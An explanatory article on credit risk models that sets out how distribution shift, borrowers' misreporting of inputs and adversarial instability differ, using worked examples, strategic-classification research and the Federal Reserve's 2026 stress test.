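# Distribution shift and input manipulation in credit risk models: how evaluation tells them apart

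## What a credit risk model predicts and two ways it can fail

A credit risk model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default on a loan, meaning fail to repay it. Its output, the probability of default (PD), covers a set period, usually a year. Lenders use PDs to decide who gets a loan, what interest rate to charge and how much money to set aside for losses. A model that worked well at first can become less accurate because borrowers or the economy have changed since its developers collected their data, or because someone has altered the information that goes into it.

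The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines a borrower as in default when the bank thinks they are unlikely to pay in full, or when they are more than 90 days late on a material debt. National supervisors may extend the 90-day limit to as many as 180 days for some consumer loans. Banks that use their own estimates of default probability to calculate capital must base them on yearly default rates over at least five years, including both good and bad years.

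The inputs describe the borrower and the loan. Many come from credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from lenders. FICO bases its credit score, the standard one in the United States, on payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). Income is not on that list, so a lender that wants it has to get it elsewhere, often from the application form. Online lenders rely more on applicants' answers because many of their borrowers have short credit histories. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual inputs for these lenders as demographic details, financial history, employment and income, the terms of the loan, and the state of the economy. It matters who supplied each figure. Another lender reported any late payment on a bureau file, whereas a stated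 income may have no source but the applicant.

The simplest common model is logistic regression, which lenders often turn into a points table called a scorecard. It adds up the inputs with a weight on each:

log(PD / (1 − PD)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default, so a one-unit increase in any input raises or lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount. Neural networks and models built from many decision trees replace the sum with a more flexible function but still produce a PD.

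### How lenders use the number

For approval, a lender can set a cut-off and refuse applicants whose PD is above it. Pricing and provisioning (setting money aside for expected losses) depend on the PD's exact value. The IFRS Foundation, which publishes accounting standards, gives an example in which a lender makes a loan of 1,000,000 currency units, estimates the 12-month PD at 0.5%, and expects to lose 25% of the amount if the borrower defaults. The lender sets aside 0.5% × 25% × 1,000,000 = 1,250. If the true PD were 1%, the correct amount would be 2,500. The interest rate also has to include 0.5% × 25% = 0.125% for the year to cover expected losses, so an error in the PD makes the price wrong too.

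The Basel Committee's 2005 working paper *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* points out that banks use their scores less for yes-or-no decisions than for pricing and calculating capital. It separates the quality of a model into whether it ranks risky borrowers above safe ones and whether its probabilities are right.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bankers often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking still gives 1. Neither measure depends on the share of defaulters in the portfolio. Calibration is how closely the predicted PDs match the default rates that follow.

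A model can become poorly calibrated while still ranking borrowers by risk as well as before. Suppose a lender sorts 10,000 borrowers into grades A, B and C and uses each grade's default rate in year 1 as its probability of default (PD). In year 2 the lender lends to another 10,000 people, and twice as many default.

| Grade | Borrowers, year 1 | Defaults, year 1 | PD assigned | Borrowers, year 2 | Defaults, year 2 | Default rate, year 2 |
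|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,700 | 200 | 4.3% | 4,400 | 400 | 9.1% |
| B | 3,000 | 300 | 10.0% | 3,000 | 600 | 20.0% |
| C | 2,300 | 500 | 21.7% | 2,600 | 1,000 | 38.5% |

In both years, half of the defaulters are in grade C, 30% in B and 20% in A. Of the non-defaulters, 20% are in C, 30% in B and 50% in A. A defaulter in C therefore outranks 80% of non-defaulters and ties with the other 20%. If a tie counts as half, and defaulters in B and A are treated the same way, the AUC is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.695 in each year, for a Gini of 0.39. Someone who monitored only the AUC would see no change. But the assigned PDs imply about 1,050 defaults in year 2, and 2,000 borrowers default, so the lender has set aside roughly half of what it needs.

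Something close to this happened with real loans. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans that the American online lender Lending Club made in 2013 and tested them on its loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.637 on 2013 loans kept out of training and 0.653 on the 2016 loans, so it ranked loans about as well in 2016 as in 2013, though not strongly in either year. Its calibration got worse, and they could not establish why from the public data.

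### Three ways the data can shift

To talk about causes it helps to write the data as a joint distribution. Let X stand for a borrower's features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for default. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome, and it splits up in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

A PD model estimates P(Y | X), the default risk of borrowers with given features. P(X) is the mix of borrowers, P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(X | Y) gives the feature profiles of defaulters and of non-defaulters. Researchers name a shift after the distribution that changes. The names vary between fields, and *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk* (Forrest and Djurovic, 2025) lists several for each kind of shift.

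**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a lender might start advertising on a student website and attract younger applicants with shorter credit histories. A 22-year-old with a given income and debts is as risky as before, but the lender now sees many more such applicants. If the model already estimated their risk correctly, its PDs stay right. But its estimates for them are poor if the training data included few of them, and those estimates now apply to a larger share of applicants. The AUC can also fall even when the PDs are right, because the new applicants may be too similar for any model to rank them well.

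**Default-rate shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Machine learning researchers call it label shift or prior shift. The table above is a pure case. A recession that doubled the number of defaulters, with the new defaulters looking just like the old ones, would produce it. Bayes' rule shows what happens to the PDs:

odds of default given X = [P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

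The first bracket stays the same, but the second rises from 1/9 to 1/4, which multiplies every borrower's odds by 2.25, whatever their grade. The lender can correct the model by adding log 2.25 ≈ 0.81 to every borrower's log-odds.

**Relationship shift**, also known as concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X). For example, when interest rates rise, households with variable-rate mortgages have larger payments and default more often than last year's applicants with the same income and debt, while households with fixed rates do not. The odds of default no longer rise by the same factor for everyone, so no single correction repairs the model, and its ranking of borrowers may also be wrong.

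The categories overlap. A default-rate shift also changes default risk at given features, though in a very regular way, as the formula shows. It changes the mix of borrowers too. In the table, grade C grows from 23% to 26% of the book. A relationship shift can leave that mix unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on monitoring pretrained models for tabular data, tested the extreme case by rewriting the outcomes in ten datasets and leaving the inputs alone. On nine of them, a monitor that used only the inputs did no better than with no shift at all (its AUC moved by at most 0.03), although the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points.

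A large change in the inputs does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped working. Forrest and Djurovic created an artificial portfolio of 3,300 loans and changed it in two ways. When they added about 5,000 borrowers to the safest group, the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, was 0.75, yet a scorecard refitted to the new data was almost the same as the old one. When they raised defaults in one small group from 5 in 100 to 47 in 142, the PSI was under 0.005, but one of the scorecard's weights fell from 2.25 to 0.23.

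### Manipulation of the inputs

In all of these shifts, the features are accurate. Input manipulation is deliberately changing the data a model receives about a borrower without changing the borrower's true risk. An applicant who earns $40,000 but writes $60,000 on the form gets a lower PD but is no more able to repay. A loan officer who earns commission can make the same change. A manipulable feature is one an applicant or loan officer can misstate like this, and the standard example is unverified income.

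Not every effort to get a better score is manipulation. Someone who pays off a credit card before applying for a mortgage has changed a feature and has probably also lowered their risk. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) separates false reports from real changes like this one, and notes that earlier work divides real changes into improvement, which affects the outcome, and gaming, which does not. Renting a credit history is gaming. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites prices of $1,000 to $2,000 for the use of another person's account, whose holder can earn about $200 a month. The resulting record may be accurate, but it gives the lender no information about whether the applicant will repay, and it counts as input manipulation by the definition above. Bureau data can therefore be manipulated, though less easily than a stated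 income.

### Instability of the model

Adversarial instability is a model's tendency to change its output greatly when someone deliberately makes a small change to the inputs. To measure it in the laboratory, researchers set a limit on the size of the change, called the attack budget and often written ε, and then search for the change within that limit that changes the output most. If f is the model and x a borrower's features, they look for the largest value of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all changes δ in which no feature moves by more than ε.

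For logistic regression, the worst case can be calculated by hand. Suppose a model has five features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a weight of −0.8 on income and weights of size 0.3 on the other four. If ε is 0.1, the worst case moves every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the PD, and the log-odds fall by 0.1 × (0.8 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.2. A PD of 10% becomes 8.3%, so this model is stable. More flexible models can have steep regions where a change of the same size moves the PD far more, and some attack algorithms are designed to find these regions.

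Random changes give a gentler test because their effects partly cancel. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each of the five features typically moves the log-odds by about 0.1, half the worst case. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, use this approach in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They shift each borrower's features many times at random, keep the correlations found in the data, and average how far the predictions move. They warn that a large response may be a defect or may reflect a real and sharp change in risk at that point, and that the measure alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. The same warning applies to worst-case tests.

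An attack experiment also needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, which features they can change and by how much. Niewzwaag and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who have no access to its workings, and grey-box attackers in between. Their own experiments alter only features that an applicant could plausibly change. A threat model for an ordinary applicant might assume that they don't know the model's weights, can state any job and income that a payslip check wouldn't catch, and can't change their bureau file. Many experiments assume a much stronger attacker. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) assumes a white-box attacker with a budget of 0.5. That budget is a statistical distance, which may have little to do with an attacker's costs. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks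 on financial models, describes its own ε of 0.1 as a first-order stress test, not a full account of those costs.

Instability and manipulation can each occur without the other, although a good part of the literature conflates them. Researchers can demonstrate instability with only a model, some data and a computer, but manipulation requires a person with a motive, a feature they can change and a fair chance of not being caught. If an applicant scored by the stable scorecard above overstates their income by one standard deviation, ten times the budget, the log-odds fall by 0.8 and a PD of 10% becomes 4.8%. The model is stable and gives income a sensible weight, but the income is false. Conversely, if a badly unstable model takes all its inputs from payroll and bureau records, there may never be an applicant who can exploit it. A laboratory attack can therefore show how much damage a specified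 attacker could do, but it does not estimate how many applicants are manipulating their inputs.

### Which cause was at work?

A lender whose model has started to do worse needs to know why, because the remedies differ. After a default-rate shift, it can correct the PDs with a single number. After a relationship shift, it should refit the model on recent loans. If applicants have begun to inflate their incomes, checking incomes would be better than refitting, because a refitted model would give stated income less weight, which would hurt honest applicants too. The lender needs a test to identify the cause, which is not obvious from performance figures. Inflated incomes also change the default rate at a given stated income, so they can look like an economic change.

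Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, and Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, describes stress testing and adversarial testing as largely separate lines of inquiry. Stress testing came out of bank risk management and estimates how loans would fare in a recession. Adversarial testing began with image recognition, and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that research on it has paid less attention to tabular data, the kind lenders use. Recent work on credit shows the same separation. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, gives lenders a procedure for tracing a loss of ranking power to sampling noise, a new mix of products, covariate shift or, for whatever remains, deterioration of the model. The procedure doesn't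 consider manipulation, so a lender who followed it would attribute the effect of inflated incomes to one of those other causes. Niewzwaag and colleagues test credit models against four kinds of attack and a mixture of them, and their research question concerns only attacks.

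## When the two failures look the same in the data

A lender knows what its past borrowers reported when they applied and whether they repaid. A simplified example shows how far this information can explain why a model has gone wrong. Half of a lender's applicants have a high income, and 4% of them default. The other half have a low income, and 12% of them default, so the overall default rate is 8%. The model has learned these rates and assigns a PD of 4% to a high income and 12% to a low one. Income is the only feature, and the lender approves everyone but charges different prices.

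Now suppose that one of four things happens:

- (a) A quarter of the low-income applicants start to report a high income. They still default at 12%.
- (b) The lender attracts more high earners, who now make up 62.5% of applicants. Everyone reports honestly, and the risk at each income level stays the same.
- (c) A recession doubles the default rate to 16%. Defaulters look like earlier defaulters, and non-defaulters look like earlier non-defaulters.
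- (d) The lender attracts contractors, whose pay is high but irregular. They report it honestly and default at 12%. They make up 12.5% of applicants and take the place of low earners.

| Case | Applicants reporting high income | Default rate, high income reported | Default rate, low income reported | Total default rate | Total the model predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8% | 8% | 0.636 |
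| (a) False reports | 62.5% | 5.6% | 12% | 8% | 7% | 0.602 |
| (b) Covariate shift | 62.5% | 4% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 0.644 |
| (c) Default-rate shift | 47.8% | 8.4% | 23.0% | 16% | 8.2% | 0.636 |
| (d) Honest contractors | 62.5% | 5.6% | 12% | 8% | 7% | 0.602 |

In case (a), 50% of applicants have a high income and report it, and another 12.5% report one they don't have. The default rate among these two groups together is (50 × 4% + 12.5 × 12%) / 62.5 = 5.6%. The model treats them all as high earners and predicts an overall default rate of 0.625 × 4% + 0.375 × 12% = 7%, so it underpredicts defaults by one eighth. In case (c), a quarter of defaulters have a high income, as before, and so do 52.2% of non-defaulters. The share of high earners is therefore 0.16 × 25% + 0.84 × 52.2% = 47.8%, and 8.4% of them default.

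When the applications arrive, the lender can't tell (a), (b) and (d) apart, because the mix of reported incomes is the same in all three, with a PSI of 0.064. The PSI is only 0.002 in the recession, which is by far the most expensive of the four cases.

Once the loans have matured, the lender can use their outcomes to narrow down the explanations. Suppose 5.6% of the people who reported a high income defaulted, and 12% of the others. A pure covariate shift would have left the high-income rate at 4%. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error of that rate is about 0.3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A default-rate shift would have raised the rate in both groups. The lender can therefore rule out (b) and (c).

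It can't separate (a) from (d). The contractors bring both a covariate shift and a relationship shift, and every number in their row matches the row for false reports. A later section covers a method that splits the loss of performance into a part due to the mix of borrowers and a part due to changed risk, but it gives the same split for both.

Many mixtures of lying and honest change also fit the data. For example, the row is the same if a tenth of the reported high incomes are false and true high earners default at 4.9%. Even if we assume that people who lie default at 12%, the false share could be anything from zero to 47% if the default rate of true high earners could have changed to any level. At 47%, true high earners would never default.

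Adding features doesn't remove the problem. An honest population could have the same joint distribution of reported features and outcomes as any set of false reports, so no statistic computed from those data alone can distinguish the two. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), a paper on explaining model performance under shift, similarly notes that infinitely many mappings could have turned the old data into the new, unless the analyst assumes that something stayed the same or knows the causal structure. Extra features can still make an honest explanation less plausible. If the new high earners all have tiny card limits, lying seems more likely, but that conclusion relies on a belief about the card limits honest high earners would have.

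The two cases still call for different remedies. Refitting would give everyone who reports a high income a PD of 5.6%, although in case (a) four-fifths of them are honest and should have a PD of 4%. Checking incomes would correct that. In the other case, a check would find nothing wrong with the contractors' reported incomes, so the lender would do better to ask about the type of employment.

### When the model causes the shift

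In case (a), applicants lie because the model rewards them for it. Strategic classification is the study of models whose users change their features to get a better result. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, use the example of a bank that trains a model to predict repayment and applicants who adjust their applications to suit it. They describe the shift in the data as one that the model itself causes, through the incentives it creates. If h(x) is the decision for an applicant with features x (+1 for approval, −1 for refusal) and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′, the applicant presents

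Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises h(x′) − c(x, x′)

Being approved instead of refused is worth 2 to an applicant, who will therefore make any change that secures approval and carries a burden of less than 2. Suppose that a lender approves stated incomes of $50,000 or more, and that each $1,000 of overstatement carries a burden of 0.1 in effort and the risk of a penalty. Anyone who earns between $30,000 and $50,000 will then state $50,000. A lender who foresees this can raise the cut-off to $70,000, so that overstating to reach it is worthwhile only for people who earn more than $50,000. But an honest applicant who earns $60,000 now has to overstate to get a loan that the lender would want to make. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, cite earlier work showing that robust models in general impose this kind of burden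 on qualified people.

A shift that the model causes will also change when the model does. If the lender in the table refits, the gap in PD between low and high reported income falls from 8 points to 6.4. Lying then brings a smaller reward, so some applicants may stop, and the new PD of 5.6% will then be too high. Contractors' risk, however, doesn't depend on the lender's weights. The lender could in principle use this difference to identify the cause, but only by changing the incentive and watching what happens, as in the field experiments in a later section.

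The theory is hard to apply to past data because it requires knowing the cost of lying. Levanon and Rosenfeld acknowledge that most work in the field assumes this cost is fixed and known. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Who's Gaming the System?*, a study of American health insurers, which report their members' diagnoses to the government and receive more money for sicker members. In their model, an insurer whose members truly have a diagnosis at rate d* reports the rate d that maximises R(d) − λc(d − d*), where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ measures the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. They prove that, because nobody outside the insurer knows d*, the reported rate gives only a lower bound on λ.

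Ranking insurers by that limit can put them in the wrong order. In Chang and colleagues' example, R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration. One insurer has λ = 10 and a true rate of 5%, and it reports 10%. A more honest insurer has λ = 30 and a true rate of 12%, and it reports about 14%. Their lower limits are 5 and 3.66, so the more honest insurer looks worse, only because its members are sicker. Chang and colleagues can recover the correct order by estimating what each insurer would have reported for the same members, provided that the members' recorded characteristics are true and capture every relevant difference between them. A lender could rank its brokers in the same way, but it couldn't learn from the ranking how many incomes are false.

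### Do people change or only their answers?

Researchers who model applicants' responses have made two opposite assumptions about P(Y | X), the risk at given features. In classic strategic classification, people change the model's inputs but not their own risk, so the risk at given reported features has to change. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, assume instead that people who acquire new features also acquire the risk that goes with them. Only the mix of features then changes, which is a covariate shift.

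In their example, an applicant has $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. Chen and colleagues' assumption implies that this person is now as risky as anyone else with $20,000 of debt and no savings. That may be true, but the applicant's net worth hasn't changed, and someone who has just emptied a savings account to please a lender may differ from someone who never had one. Chen and colleagues also analyse a model that causes a default-rate shift, in which people copy whichever group the model treats more successfully. A model can therefore cause a shift without any false reports.

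Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, work out what each assumption implies for the data. If the features only correlate with the outcome, changing them doesn't change the outcome. The default rate at any value after the change is then the average of the original default rates of the people who now have that value. In the income example, that is (50/62.5) × 4% + (12.5/62.5) × 12% = 5.6%, the figure for case (a). If the features cause the outcome, and are independent of any causes the lender can't observe, P(Y | X) stays the same. So if income itself enables people to repay, and a quarter of the low earners found better-paid jobs, they would default at 4%, as in case (b).

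The contractors break the condition about unobserved causes. Irregular pay is a cause of default that the lender doesn't observe, and it is more common among the new high earners than the old ones. The lender can therefore use outcomes to check whether the risk at given reported features has changed, but a change wouldn't establish that anyone lied.

### Gaming and real improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the distinction between gaming and improvement into a formal definition. They compare the average outcome after people respond to a model with the average outcome if they hadn't:

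I = E[Y after people respond] − E[Y]

Here Y is something desirable, such as repayment. If I is above zero, the model encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. In the income example, 92% of borrowers repay before any change. False reports leave this at 92%, so I = 0. If the same people instead found better-paid jobs and their risk fell to 4%, repayment would rise to 93%, making I one percentage point.

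The definition depends on what would have happened to the same people if they hadn't responded, which nobody observes directly. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a model that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. Checking whether a model uses causal features isn't enough to tell whether it encourages improvement. A small overdraft might not itself cause repayment, but if the easiest way to reduce an overdraft is to spend less each month, a model that rewards small overdrafts could still make people safer borrowers.

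The same model can also lead some applicants to manipulate their inputs and others to improve. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), each person chooses between manipulation, improvement and doing nothing. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further, and the effect of either is uncertain. Suppose that approval is worth 1, that manipulation costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 40 points, and that improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0 and 100, with every value in the range equally likely. A person 10 points short of the cut-off does better to manipulate (0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65) than to improve (0.90 − 0.3 = 0.60). A person 30 points short does better to improve (0.40 against 0.15), and a person 80 points short does nothing. A lender with applicants like these would see a mixture of false and real changes. In the income example, such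 a mixture leaves the false share anywhere between zero and 47%.

One proposed defence is to use only features that cause the outcome. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses the number of safety features, which affects accidents, and the colour of the car, which doesn't. A customer can lower the premium by choosing another colour without becoming safer. If the insurer drops colour, customers can lower their premiums only by fitting safety features, and the remaining shift is a covariate shift.

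Bechavod and colleagues show how a lender who doesn't know which features cause the outcome could find out by refitting the model. When people improve a feature because the model rewards it, their outcomes improve only if the feature is a cause. If it isn't, its correlation with the outcome weakens, and the refitted model relies on it less.

Both ideas assume that people really change the feature. Bechavod and colleagues explicitly exclude deceit, which would leave outcomes the same whether the feature mattered or not. In case (a), income matters as much as before and only the reports have become less reliable, but a lender who refits sees the effect of income shrink from 8 points to 6.4 and may conclude that income matters less than it thought. True income is a cause of repayment, but that doesn't make stated income safe to use, because an applicant can change the stated figure without changing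 their true income.

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* uses this gap between a feature and its copy to estimate how many reports are false. Its method compares the effect of the feature in clean data, from a time or place where nobody had a reason to lie, with the apparent effect in the new data. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

share of high reports that are false = (effect in clean data − effect in new data) / effect in clean data

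In case (a), a high income lowers default risk by 8 points in the clean data and by 6.4 in the new data. The formula gives (−8 + 6.4) / −8 = 20%, which is correct, since 12.5 of every 62.5 reports of high income are false. The formula also gives 20% for the contractors, although none of them lied. The method assumes that the true effect of the feature is the same in both datasets, which is false for the contractors.

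The paper tests the method on simulated loan fraud. It takes the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit card customers, invents an employment status for each, and makes 20% of the reports of employment false. Over 100 repetitions, the method estimates that share accurately. An anomaly detector fails because a false claim to have a job looks like a true one. The simulation keeps the effect of employment on the outcome the same before and after the model comes into use, so it doesn't test the hard case.

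A test on American health insurance claims partly guards against this problem. The method detects false reports of two diagnoses that raise an insurer's payment and none, within the margin of error, of two that don't. If the relation between diagnoses and deaths had changed in general, reports of the second pair should have looked false too. The comparison would still miss a change that affected only the diagnoses that raise payment.

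### An attack as a worst-case shift

Some researchers would object that a lender doesn't need to separate the causes. On this view an attack is simply the worst shift that could happen within some limit, and a model that can withstand the worst can withstand everything milder. The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define as the search for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in a given set. They note its close connection to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. The quantity of interest is

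worst-case risk = the largest expected loss under any distribution Q within distance ε of the observed data

A common choice of distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records in one dataset must move to turn it into another. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual attack experiment is the special case in which ε limits how far each record may move. The worst-case risk is then exactly the loss under a standard attack. If ε limits only the average movement, the attacker is stronger, because they can move some records further than ε by moving others less. Suppose four applicants are 0.05, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.6 away from approval. An attacker who can move each by at most 0.1 gets two approved. An attacker who can move them by 0.1 on average has a total of 0.4 available, and can get three approved because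 the first three need only 0.33.

The equivalence covers only shifts that leave the total default rate unchanged. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, set the distance to infinity whenever an outcome changes, as Bai and colleagues do, so a shift can change applicants' records but not whether they default. In the income example, the false reports are at a finite distance from the original data, because moving 12.5% of applicants from low to high income reproduces them. The contractors' data are identical to the false reports, so they are at the same distance. But the covariate shift lowers the total default rate to 7% and the recession raises it to 16%, so both are infinitely far away. A guarantee based on this distance would cover the false incomes but not the recession.

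Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, use a broader measure that allows both kinds of change. They ask how small a change to the data is enough to raise a model's expected loss to a chosen level, and they let the change alter records, reweight them, or both. Altering covers measurement errors and malicious attacks, and reweighting covers changes in the population. The cost of changing a record ẑ with weight ŵ into a record z with weight w is

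c = θ₁ · w · d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ · (φ(w) − φ(ŵ))₊

where d is the squared distance between the two records' features, φ penalises weights that differ from 1, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. An infinite θ₁ rules out altered records, and an infinite θ₂ rules out reweighting.

Measuring both changes in one framework can help a lender choose a model. Blanchet and colleagues compared three neural networks that predict income from American survey data. Adversarial training gave the most stability against altered records, while a method that emphasises the records with the highest losses gave the most stability against reweighting. Because protection against one kind of change doesn't fully carry over to the other, a lender that tested for only one could choose the wrong model. The measure can also be limited to a single feature, so a lender could check how much its model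 depends on stated income.

The framework also divides the extra loss into a part from altered records and a part from reweighting, but this division can't identify the cause because it depends on θ₁ and θ₂, which the analyst chooses. Blanchet and colleagues show that, with the same model and data, lowering θ₁ attributes more of the loss to altered records and lowering θ₂ attributes more to reweighting. In the income example, a lender can reproduce the data in case (a) either by altering the incomes of 12.5% of applicants or by altering nothing and counting each high-income defaulter 1.75 times, each high-income non-defaulter 1.23 times and everyone with a low income 0.75 times. The framework selects whichever change is smaller under the chosen θ₁ and θ₂, regardless of whether anyone lied.

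A worst-case bound is useful when a lender wants to know how much it could lose. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* proves that the loss after people respond to a model can't exceed the worst case over all the responses open to them, even if the lender doesn't know what they want. This limit holds only if the set of allowed changes includes the one that happens. The ranking of models by worst-case risk also depends on the loss function. Le and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers, a model that no allowed attack fools can have a higher worst-case risk than one that attacks fool almost every time.

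A bound can also be very cautious. Suppose that up to an eighth of all applicants could falsely report a high income. The default rate among reported high earners is highest if the liars are exactly the low earners who will default, who make up 6% of all applicants. Then 56% of applicants report a high income and 8/56 = 14.3% of them default, compared with 5.6% in case (a). A lender could hold enough capital to survive that rate, but if it used the rate to set prices, it would charge honest high earners for a PD more than three times their own. And since the bound is the same whether the new high earners are liars or contractors, the lender can't use it to decide whether to check incomes or ask about employment.

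## Supervisors' stress tests and validation rules

Bank supervisors strongly influence how lenders test their credit models. In the United States and Europe, they run stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession, and they oversee how banks check the models they use every day. The stress tests deal with economic change and rely on what banks report about their borrowers. The rules for checking models cover more kinds of failure, and the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) includes deliberate attacks among them.

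### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests whether each large bank has enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, to get through a deep recession. It runs these tests under a law that Congress passed after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Federal Reserve (2026) published its latest results, for 32 banks, on 24 June 2026.

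The test starts with a scenario. The 2026 scenario was a severe global recession in which US unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), staff first choose a path for unemployment and then make the other measures of economic activity consistent with it, using US recessions since the Second World War as a guide.

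Banks provide the rest of the inputs by reporting their finances and the characteristics of their loans. The Federal Reserve puts these reports and the scenario into its own models, so the results don't depend on the models that banks use to approve loans. In the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*, the loss on most types of loan in each quarter is

loss = PD × LGD × EAD

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank doesn't recover. EAD, or exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes when they default. The provisioning example in the first section multiplied the same three quantities.

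The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* puts total losses at $708 billion over nine quarters, including $625 billion from loans. In this scenario, the banks lose 1.5% of their home mortgage balances, 9.0% of their business loans and 17.1% of their credit card balances.

The Fed then calculates how these losses affect capital. Each quarter, a bank has to cover that quarter's loan losses and adjust its reserve to cover the next four quarters of losses. Over the whole period, this costs the 32 banks $635 billion. Trading losses and other items cost another $83 billion. The banks earn $719 billion before these losses, so they end up with a pre-tax profit of about $1 billion. Their combined CET1 ratio starts at 12.8%, falls to 11.2% in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7% by the end. The fall of 1.6 percentage points is equivalent to about $200 billion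 of capital.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. Projected loan losses rose, partly because balances had grown, but higher interest income more than offset the increase. The smaller fall therefore doesn't mean that the loans had become safer. The capital ratio reflects credit risk and everything else that affects a bank's profits, so loan losses are a better guide to what the credit models predict.

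The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* also assumes, for simplicity, that banks' balance sheets stay the same throughout the recession. A real bank might tighten its lending standards or attract different customers, which would change its mix of borrowers. The Fed's test mostly leaves out this kind of covariate shift and estimates how much more often a bank's existing borrowers would default.

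### What the scenario changes in the credit card model

Credit cards account for $203 billion of the losses, more than any other type of loan. The Fed's card model estimates the chance that each account defaults in each quarter. An account is in default if the payment is at least 120 days late, the borrower is bankrupt or the bank has written off the debt. The main inputs for the PD are:

| Input | Where it comes from | Does the scenario change it? |
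|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Bank's report, using a credit bureau score | No |
| Balance | Bank's report | No |
| Credit limit | Bank's report | No |
| Type of card | Bank's report | No |
| Payment status (up to date or late) | Bank's report | No |
| Unemployment rate | Scenario, which the Fed converts into a rate for each state | Yes |

The model is a logistic regression like the one in the first section, with separate versions for active accounts, inactive accounts and accounts behind on payments. It also has separate versions for defaults in the first quarter, the next two quarters and the six quarters after that. LGD is a fixed percentage based on past recoveries. For EAD, the Fed adds part of the credit limit to the current balance, because people often borrow more on a card before they default.

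Suppose each extra point of unemployment adds 0.15 to an account's log-odds of default, and unemployment rises by 5 points. The log-odds rise by 0.75, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so a 1% chance of default in a quarter becomes 2.1%. Suppose also that the account has a $4,000 balance and a $10,000 limit, the borrower is likely to draw another 20% of the limit, and the bank recovers 10% of the debt. The expected loss then rises from 1% × 90% × $6,000 = $54 to $113. A model this simple multiplies the odds by 2.1 for every similar account in the same state, much as a default-rate shift would.

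The mortgage model uses more of the scenario, taking the Fed's paths for house prices, mortgage rates, Treasury yields and unemployment. Banks supply the borrower's credit score, the type of interest rate, the payment status and the loan-to-value ratio at origination.

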